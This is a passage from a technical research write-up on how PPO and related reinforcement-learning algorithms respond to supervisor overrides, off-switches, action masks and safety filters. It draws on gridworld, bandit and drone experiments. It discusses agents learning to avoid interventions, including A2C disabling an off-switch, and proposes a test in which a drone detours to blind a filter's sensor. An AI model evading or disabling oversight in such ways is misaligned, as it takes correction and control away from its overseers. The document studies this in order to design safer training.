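The designer can supply the missing distinction by choosing what counts as part of the environment. If Q-learning records the action the policy chose before the whisky changed it, the drunken stumbling counts as part of the environment, like a slippery floor. Q-learning would then learn that "right" rarely moves the agent right after a drink, and it would avoid the flask. In the off-switch world, the same program could record executed actions instead and still ignore the button. As with sampled logging in PPO, recording the chosen action works only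 if the replacement depends on nothing beyond the state and that action.

In these worlds, a designer can make Q-learning ignore a supervisor's interruptions but account for the effects of whisky by choosing which action to log. PPO does not offer this choice, because later overrides enter its advantages whichever action it records. It therefore accounts for the whisky, as the designer wants, but also for the interruptions, which it should ignore.

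### A bandit that inverts the policy

Langlois and Everitt also tested a supervisor that responds to the policy's probabilities. A *bandit* is a world with one state, where each episode is a single choice between several arms. Theirs has three arms with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the supervisor favours whatever the policy avoids:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi) = \frac{e^{-3\pi(a)}}{\sum_b e^{-3\pi(b)}}.$$

If the policy always chooses the best arm, its probabilities are (1, 0, 0). The three exponentials are then 0.05, 1 and 1, which give executed probabilities of 0.024, 0.488 and 0.488. The average reward is 0.024 − 0.488 = −0.46. To do well, a policy must put most of its probability on arms other than the best one.

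| Learner | Final policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | −0.46 |
| REINFORCE | (0.51, 0.49, 0.00) | −0.54 |
| Evolution strategy | (0.02, 0.33, 0.65) | 0.55 |

The three value-based learners correctly estimate that the first arm gives the most reward when it takes effect, and then choose it as if it always took effect. Empirical Sarsa does no better than the others here because this world has no later steps. The evolution strategy compares whole policies by the reward they receive, so it finds the inversion.

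REINFORCE did worse than Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt say that it can be shown to behave differently from the other algorithms, but they don't explain how. Their figures are also hard to interpret, because −0.54 is the reward of a policy averaged over 100 runs. If half the runs had settled on the first arm and half on the second, the average policy would look the same, but the runs would have earned about −0.23 on average.

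The previous section's formulas explain why a policy gradient can do so badly here. With executed logging and an accurate critic, the average push on an arm's score is P_A(a)A(a). Differentiating the average reward J of this bandit gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi(a)} = -3\,P_A(a)\,A(a).$$

So the gradient raises an arm's score when a higher probability for that arm would lower the reward, and vice versa. It raises the first arm's score because that arm gives a high reward when executed, but this makes the supervisor execute it less. For a softmax policy, following this gradient in small steps lowers the average reward until the policy reaches (0.67, 0.33, 0), where the average reward is −0.58, the lowest of any policy. The best policy is its mirror image, (0, 0.33, 0.67), which has an average reward of 0.58 and is very close to what the evolution strategy found.

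REINFORCE's average result, like this prediction, is a mixture of the first two arms with none of the third, but the proportions differ. Without a critic, the same calculation gives (1, 0, 0). Neither version gives an even split, so the REINFORCE result remains partly unexplained.

### What is known about PPO itself

Two recent projects trained PPO in settings related to these worlds, but neither tests whether standard PPO learns to avoid overrides.

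Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained PPO and A2C with a special reward meant to make the agents neutral about how long an episode lasts. According to the summary *Towards shutdownable agents*, a neutral agent never gives anything up to make longer or shorter episodes more likely. In tests, the PPO agents were 11% more useful than baseline agents, and the A2C agents were 18% more useful. Shutdown in this work shortens the episode rather than replacing an action. The special reward is also meant to remove the incentive that the off-switch world is designed to reveal, so the results are weak evidence about PPO with an ordinary reward.

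In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) use Langlois and Everitt's model and override PPO's actions during training. Their simulated drone flies to a destination among moving aircraft, and a supervisor sometimes takes over the steering for 5 to 20 steps. The share of training episodes with a takeover rises from zero to half over the first 2 million of 5 million training steps.

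Their program stores the probability of the action the policy drew, but sets that action's advantage to zero on every overridden step. They reason that the policy should get neither credit nor blame for a command the drone never carried out. The critic still learns from the real rewards. In the previous section's three-action example, this *masking* gives average pushes of 0.30 for safe, −0.16 for risky and −0.14 for stop, the same as the split objective. The policy learns nothing directly from having its risky choice blocked, but overrides later in the rollout still affect the advantages of earlier actions. Masked PPO therefore responds to overrides much as Empirical Sarsa does.

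That could make the drone avoid situations in which the supervisor takes over, but the experiment could not reveal this because the takeovers in training came at random times, whatever the drone did. Conrad and colleagues also tested a supervisor that steps in when another aircraft comes within 2 metres, but only after training had finished. Training PPO with that supervisor and counting how often the drone triggers it would directly test whether the drone learns to avoid takeovers.

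The study examined what happens when the policy gets control back. The drone's network has a memory that keeps updating while someone else is steering. In 15% of matched pairs of flights, the interrupted drone crashed after the handover and the uninterrupted one did not. This fell to between 4% and 6% for networks that received a signal about overrides. So an override can make the learner's later behaviour worse even when the learner has no incentive to avoid it.

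These predictions have not been tested directly. They follow from the derivation, for standard PPO with an accurate critic and enough exploration. In the bandit, PPO starts with equal probabilities for the three arms.

| World | Sampled logging | Executed logging | Corrected logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Presses the button | Presses the button | Presses the button |
| Whisky and gold | Avoids the whisky | Avoids the whisky | Avoids the whisky |
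| Inverting bandit | Drifts, with no average gradient | Approaches the worst policy, at about −0.58 | Stalls near (0.36, 0.36, 0.27), at about −0.09 |

The logging convention makes no difference to the main decision in the two grid worlds, because nothing overrides the robot when it turns towards the button or the flask. The sampled and executed actions are identical at that step, so the policy's probability is the true probability of the executed action. The later rewards used to evaluate the choice are also the same under all three conventions.

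The three logging methods differ in what the policy learns after the robot drinks the whisky. With four possible moves and 90% of them replaced at random, sampled logging still gives the right gradient, but it is a tenth as strong as it would be without the whisky. Executed logging also teaches the robot the way to the gold, and the robot learns from the random moves too. Corrected logging stops reinforcing a good move once the policy gives it a probability of about 0.31. The true probability of that move is then 0.256, so the ratio starts at 1.2 and clipping removes the sample. But a robot that moves at random nine times in ten does badly whatever its policy, so it should learn to avoid the whisky in all three cases.

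In the bandit, the override affects the choice that PPO is learning about. With sampled logging, the reward does not depend on which arm the policy drew, because the supervisor picks an arm using only the policy's probabilities. The average gradient is therefore zero for every policy, and only noise changes the policy.

Executed logging leads towards the worst policy, as calculated above. Reusing each batch would shift the mixture slightly towards the second arm, because clipping removes the losing arm's samples first, but would barely change the reward. With corrected logging, the first arm's ratio passes 1.2 soon after training begins, and before long clipping removes every sample. The policy then stops changing, which in this world prevents a worse outcome.

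The off-switch world would therefore test the broad claim that PPO takes later overrides into account. If PPO explored the button thoroughly and still did not press it, the derivation would be wrong. The bandit would test the more detailed claims about logging with only one state and three arms.

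## Evidence from safety filters, action masks and action limits

Engineers often train PPO in settings where the policy's actions can be changed or blocked, for example by motor limits, the rules of a game, or a safety filter that vetoes dangerous commands. These cases are the closest thing to direct evidence on how PPO responds to overrides, because researchers have trained PPO itself in them. When the program stored the sampled action, PPO mostly learned to avoid interventions that greatly reduced its reward. When the program stored the executed action, or removed forbidden choices in advance, the policy came to rely on the intervention. Only the work on masks removed the intervention after training to test how the policy performed without it.

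### Limits on continuous actions

For a robot with continuous actions, PPO usually draws each motor command from a bell curve, which has no upper or lower limit, but the motor has a limited range. If that range is −1 to 1 and the policy draws 2.5, the environment applies 1.

According to *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018), programs usually clip the command to the motor's range before executing it but compute the gradient as if they had not, which is sampled logging. The limit depends only on the sampled action, so the gradient is correct on average, as the earlier derivation predicts, but it is noisy.

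Suppose the bell curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 32% of draws fall outside the motor's range. With an advantage of +1, a draw of 1.1 pushes the mean up by 1.1 and a draw of 2.5 pushes it up by 2.5. The difference between the two pushes carries no information, because the motor did the same thing both times.

Fujita and Maeda's remedy gives every draw beyond a limit the same push. Write α and β for the lower and upper limits, and Π(x) for the probability of drawing a value below x. The remedy replaces the usual log probability of a draw u with

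$$\log \Pi(\alpha)\ \text{ if } u \le \alpha, \qquad \log \pi(u)\ \text{ if } \alpha < u < \beta, \qquad \log\big(1-\Pi(\beta)\big)\ \text{ if } u \ge \beta.$$

In the example, every draw above 1 now pushes the mean up by 1.53, the average push from those draws before. Fujita and Maeda prove that their method always gives the same gradient on average as the earlier one and is never noisier. It records the executed action and uses the gradient of log P_A from the earlier derivation, which is possible here because the designer knows exactly how the motor treats each command.

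PPO's probability ratio has the same problem. If training moves the mean from 0 to 0.1, the ratio becomes 1.11 for the draw of 1.1 and 1.28 for the draw of 2.5. With the usual clip range and a positive advantage, PPO keeps the first sample and drops the second, though both produced the same movement. With the remedy, both ratios are 1.16.

To test the remedy, Fujita and Maeda trained PPO 50 times with each method on ten MuJoCo tasks, for a million steps per run, and compared average performance over the whole run. Their p-values show a significant improvement on seven tasks, although they count only three in the text. In longer runs of 10 million steps, the remedy raised the average on Humanoid from 3,107 to 3,650 but did slightly worse on HumanoidStandup. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) lists the remedy among the less frequently used changes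 to PPO.

Neither method discourages the policy from exceeding the limits, and a policy can exploit them. Fujita and Maeda point out that a policy that samples from a bell curve can easily learn to choose a limit with high probability by moving its mean towards that end. With a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3, the robot applies full torque 98% of the time, which it could not do with a mean inside the range. The policy then relies on the limit to turn a wide spread of commands into one steady action. With a motor of twice the range, the same network would apply the full doubled torque only 84% of the time. A designer can add a penalty for large commands to prevent this, but the reward then depends on the command before it is cut, so the remedy applies only to the later rewards.

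### Masks on illegal moves

In games, a *mask* usually rules out illegal actions before the policy samples. It sets the score of every illegal action to a huge negative number, so the softmax gives that action practically no probability. The policy never samples an illegal action, so the sampled action is always the one executed.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show that masking invalid actions still gives a proper policy gradient, provided the program treats the mask as part of the policy. In their example, four actions have equal scores, the third is illegal, and the policy draws the first and earns a return of 1. When the gradient calculation includes the mask, the gradients for the four scores are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. If the program uses the mask for sampling but leaves it out of the gradient calculation, which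 they call *naive* masking, the gradients are +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

With naive masking, the masked policy collects the data, but the ratios and gradients are computed from the unmasked policy. Even the first gradient step is therefore off-policy, in the sense that the data come from a different policy than the one being updated. The usual check that every ratio is 1 at that step would not detect this, because the ratios compare the new and old unmasked probabilities, which are still identical.

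The mismatch also distorts PPO's measures of how much the policy has changed. Suppose a state has 576 possible choices, only two of them legal, and every choice has the same score. If training raises both legal scores by 0.5, the masked policy is unchanged and still picks each legal choice half the time, but each one's unmasked ratio rises to about 1.65, well outside the clip range. Stable-Baselines3's estimate of the KL divergence would be about 0.15, ten times its early-stopping threshold for a target of 0.01.

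Huang and Ontañón tested PPO on μRTS, a simple strategy game in which a worker harvests resources and carries them to a base. At each step the policy picks a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares hold a unit that it can command, so a random choice is legal one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 300 on the largest. These are the average returns over four runs, with the share of training that each method needed to solve the task:

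| Map | Mask in sampling and gradient | Naive masking | Trained with the mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 (9%) | 59.6 (12%) | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (14%) | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (31%) | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 (18%) | 38.5 (49%) | 17.4 |

Naive masking mostly reached the same returns but took longer, and the delay grew with the number of illegal actions. So PPO can still learn from a gradient computed for the wrong policy, at least on a task this simple.

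The last column is the clearest evidence that a policy can depend on an intervention. Policies trained with the mask lost between a sixth and more than half of their return when it was removed. On the largest map, they chose a square with no unit of their own about 151 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. The mask had kept the gradient on the scores of illegal actions at zero, so training had never directly taught the network to avoid those actions.

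The policies had still learned something, since on the largest map they chose a usable square about a quarter of the time, compared with one time in 300 at random. Raising the scores of legal choices makes illegal ones relatively less likely, and the network may generalize this to other states.

The same study also tested a real override, which is more informative about how PPO itself responds. In a separate set of runs, PPO trained without a mask and the game discarded illegal orders, with an optional penalty for each one. Even without the penalty, when an illegal order only wasted time, PPO on the smallest map cut its illegal choices to about 5 per episode, compared with up to 175 for a random policy. PPO had learned to avoid being overridden, as the derivation for sampled logging predicts.

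On the three larger maps, PPO without a penalty almost never reached a reward and kept choosing illegal actions nearly all the time. A penalty of 0.01 almost eliminated illegal actions on every map, but returns on the larger maps were still no higher than 1. The policies had learned to give orders to the right units without learning to harvest. A low rate of intervention can therefore mean that a policy has learned only to avoid the actions that trigger intervention.

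### Filters that change unsafe actions

A *safety filter* checks each action against a model of the system and changes any that might lead to harm. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds on a simulated drone that has to hover at a target. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or one supplied by a backup controller. *Projection* substitutes the closest safe action. *Masking* lets the policy choose only among safe actions.

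All three used the same safety test. The researchers computed a set of states from which some action can always keep the drone inside the set, whatever the disturbances. The filter accepts an action only if every state it could lead to is also in the set. They trained PPO for 200,000 steps, with 30 passes over each batch of 512, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

The experiments also varied what the program stored, so they are the most direct test of the logging conventions. The table shows PPO's results after training, with the filter still on. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages are the share of steps on which the filter changed the action. PPO's actions came either from a continuous range of commands or from a fixed list.

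| Filter | Stored action | Continuous: reward | Continuous: interventions | List: reward | List: interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random safe replacement | Executed | −0.43 | 86% | −0.42 | 82% |
| Random safe replacement | Sampled | −0.39 | 23% | −0.13 | 2% |
| Random safe replacement | Sampled, with penalty | −0.28 | 10% | −0.11 | 0% |
| Projection | Executed | −0.44 | 68% | −0.44 | 74% |
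| Projection | Sampled | −0.31 | 47% | −0.34 | 46% |
| Projection | Sampled, with penalty | −0.33 | 44% | −0.24 | 2% |

With executed logging, the filter controlled most of the flight. This fits the derivation, in which executed logging gives no direct credit or blame for a choice that the filter replaced. With sampled logging, PPO blamed a bad replacement on the proposal that led to it, and made fewer such proposals.

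The contrast was much weaker when Krasowski and colleagues ran the same comparison with two off-policy algorithms, TD3 and SAC. Under random replacement, the filter changed 7% of TD3's actions with executed logging and 12% with sampled logging, and 5% of SAC's actions with either. These algorithms learn the value of whichever action took effect, so they can use a replaced action as ordinary data, whereas PPO treats it as one its own policy chose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend storing the executed action only for off-policy methods.

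The effect also depends on the task. On an easier problem, balancing a pendulum, PPO with continuous commands and random replacement needed the filter on at most 1% of steps under both logging conventions. With projection, executed logging again left the policy heavily dependent on the filter, which intervened on 76% of steps, while sampled logging reduced interventions to almost zero.

On the drone, sampled logging worked much better with random replacement than with projection, especially when PPO chose from a list of commands. This is likely because a random action disturbs a hovering drone, so a proposal that triggers one receives noticeably less reward. Projection executes nearly the action the policy proposed, so PPO has little to gain by proposing a different one. The backup controller results also fit this explanation. The controller steers the drone competently, and PPO with a list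 of commands and sampled logging left it in charge on 41% of steps.

Krasowski and colleagues found that projection often leaves the drone at the edge of the safe region, where fewer actions are safe at the next step, so one intervention tends to lead to another. PPO's advantages should include this delayed effect. But results vary widely between runs. With a list of commands and sampled logging, the 46% for projection has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, and only some policies seem to have learned to keep away from the edge.

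With masking, PPO scored −0.43 when commands were continuous and −0.25 when it chose them from a list. The continuous version of masking was new and fairly crude. It mapped the policy's full output range onto a box of safe commands, so the same output could produce a different movement in each state.

### One filter, two ways to describe it

Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the best achievable value is the same whether a projection filter counts as part of the environment or as part of the policy. For any policy, both descriptions produce the same executed actions, and therefore the same states and rewards. Conversely, any safe policy has a counterpart whose actions, once filtered, produce the same behaviour.

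This is reassuring about reward, but it doesn't show whether the policy depends on the filter. Suppose actions up to 1 are safe and the filter reduces larger ones to 1. Policies that propose 1, 1.5 and 3 then all execute 1 and earn the same return. If 1 is the best safe action, all three are optimal with the filter, but only the first would behave the same way without it.

For learners with deterministic policies, such as TD3, this action aliasing removes gradient information in one of two places. If the filter is part of the environment, a perfectly accurate critic gives all the aliased actions the same value, so the critic's gradient is zero in the direction that leads back to safety. If the filter is part of the policy, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by the filter's derivative, which is zero in that direction.

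The second loss is worse in practice, because the zero derivative is exact, while errors in a real critic can give the flat region some slope. In Markgraf and colleagues' tests, TD3 did clearly worse on three of four tasks with the filter inside the policy than with it in the environment. On a navigation task, for example, its return was −51 rather than −34.

PPO uses neither of these derivatives, but aliasing still affects it through the advantages. With a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of PPO's draws are below 1, and PPO can compare them with the rest. With a mean of 3, only about one draw in 30,000 is below 1. Nearly every sample then has the same executed action and the same expected return, so PPO gets almost no signal about which way to move the mean. If the edge of the safe range is the best action, the few draws inside the range have lower returns, and PPO's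 gradient pushes the mean further out. The same happens with the motor limit, since limiting a command to a fixed range is a simple projection.

The usual repair subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

$$h = w\,\lVert u - u_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2.$$

Here u is the sampled action, u_safe is the executed one and w is a weight that the designer chooses. With w = 0.5, the penalty is 0.125 for proposing 1.5 and 2 for proposing 3, so the three policies no longer receive the same reward. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic also learns to predict future corrections, and the policy can learn to avoid states that lead to them.

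Markgraf and colleagues ran their experiments with TD3 and A2C, not PPO. Of the two, A2C is the better guide to PPO. The table shows A2C's test results with the filter in the environment, averaged over seven training runs. Each cell gives the return, then the number of interventions per episode.

| Task | No penalty | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177, 170 | −25, 0.5 | −156, 39 |
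| Drone | −66, 200 | −53, 98 | −52, 80 |
| Heating and battery control | −14.1, 17 | −13.9, 7 | −13.4, 2 |
| Navigation around obstacles | −19, 57 | −41, 97 | −56, 100 |

On the first three tasks, the penalty reduced interventions and improved the return, although too large a penalty undid most of the gain on the pendulum. On the navigation task, it increased interventions and lowered the return. An obstacle always lies between the start and the goal in that task, so the best route runs along the edge of the safe region, and the penalty conflicts with the task. This conflict explains the lower return but not the extra interventions, since the policy was penalized for each one. The increase suggests that training had broken down.

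Krasowski and colleagues used a simpler penalty, a constant amount per intervention, and still got large reductions with PPO. Markgraf and colleagues report that penalties proportional to the correction often work better than constant ones. They say that Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2025), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, confirmed this in experiments with real drones.

### Avoiding a filter and avoiding a supervisor

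Except in the test without masks, researchers ran these policies with the intervention still in place, so the intervention rate is the best available evidence of how they would behave alone, though it is imperfect. Without the filter, a policy that triggers it on 86% of steps would immediately start taking actions that the filter had blocked. Some of those might be harmless, since a filter also rejects actions that it cannot verify as safe. A rate of 2% does not guarantee that a policy would be safe alone, because the researchers measured it in states that the filter had helped the drone to stay in. A single uncorrected mistake could take the drone somewhere it had never trained.

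Running each trained policy with the filter logging the actions it would override, but leaving them unchanged, would answer the question in simulation. It would also distinguish a policy that has learned what is safe from one that has learned to stay where the filter rarely overrides its actions, even if the two have similar results in the tables.

These filters are also a poor model of a human with an off-switch. Each one applies a fixed rule to the current state and the proposed action. The drone cannot disable the filter, feed it false information or avoid its checks. It can reduce interventions only by proposing safer actions or staying away from the edge of the safe region, and the designer wants both. A falling intervention rate is therefore a success here, whereas in the off-switch world the same sensitivity to lost reward led A2C to press the button that disabled the off-switch.

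The penalty reduces the policy's dependence on a filter by rewarding it for avoiding corrections. If the corrections came from a person, the same penalty would reward the policy for escaping oversight in any way the environment allowed. A designer who adds it needs to be confident that the policy can avoid corrections only by behaving more safely.

A small change to the drone task would test this. Suppose one part of the room blocks the sensor the filter depends on, and flying there slightly reduces the reward. With random replacement and sampled logging, PPO should learn to detour there whenever the expected loss from replaced actions exceeds the reward lost by the detour, and a penalty on interventions should make it do so sooner. With projection and no penalty, an intervention reduces the reward so little that PPO might never learn the detour.

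A filter that adapts to the learner, such as one an engineer tightens between batches, would need a separate experiment, because PPO's gradient leaves out the policy's effect on the filter's rule.
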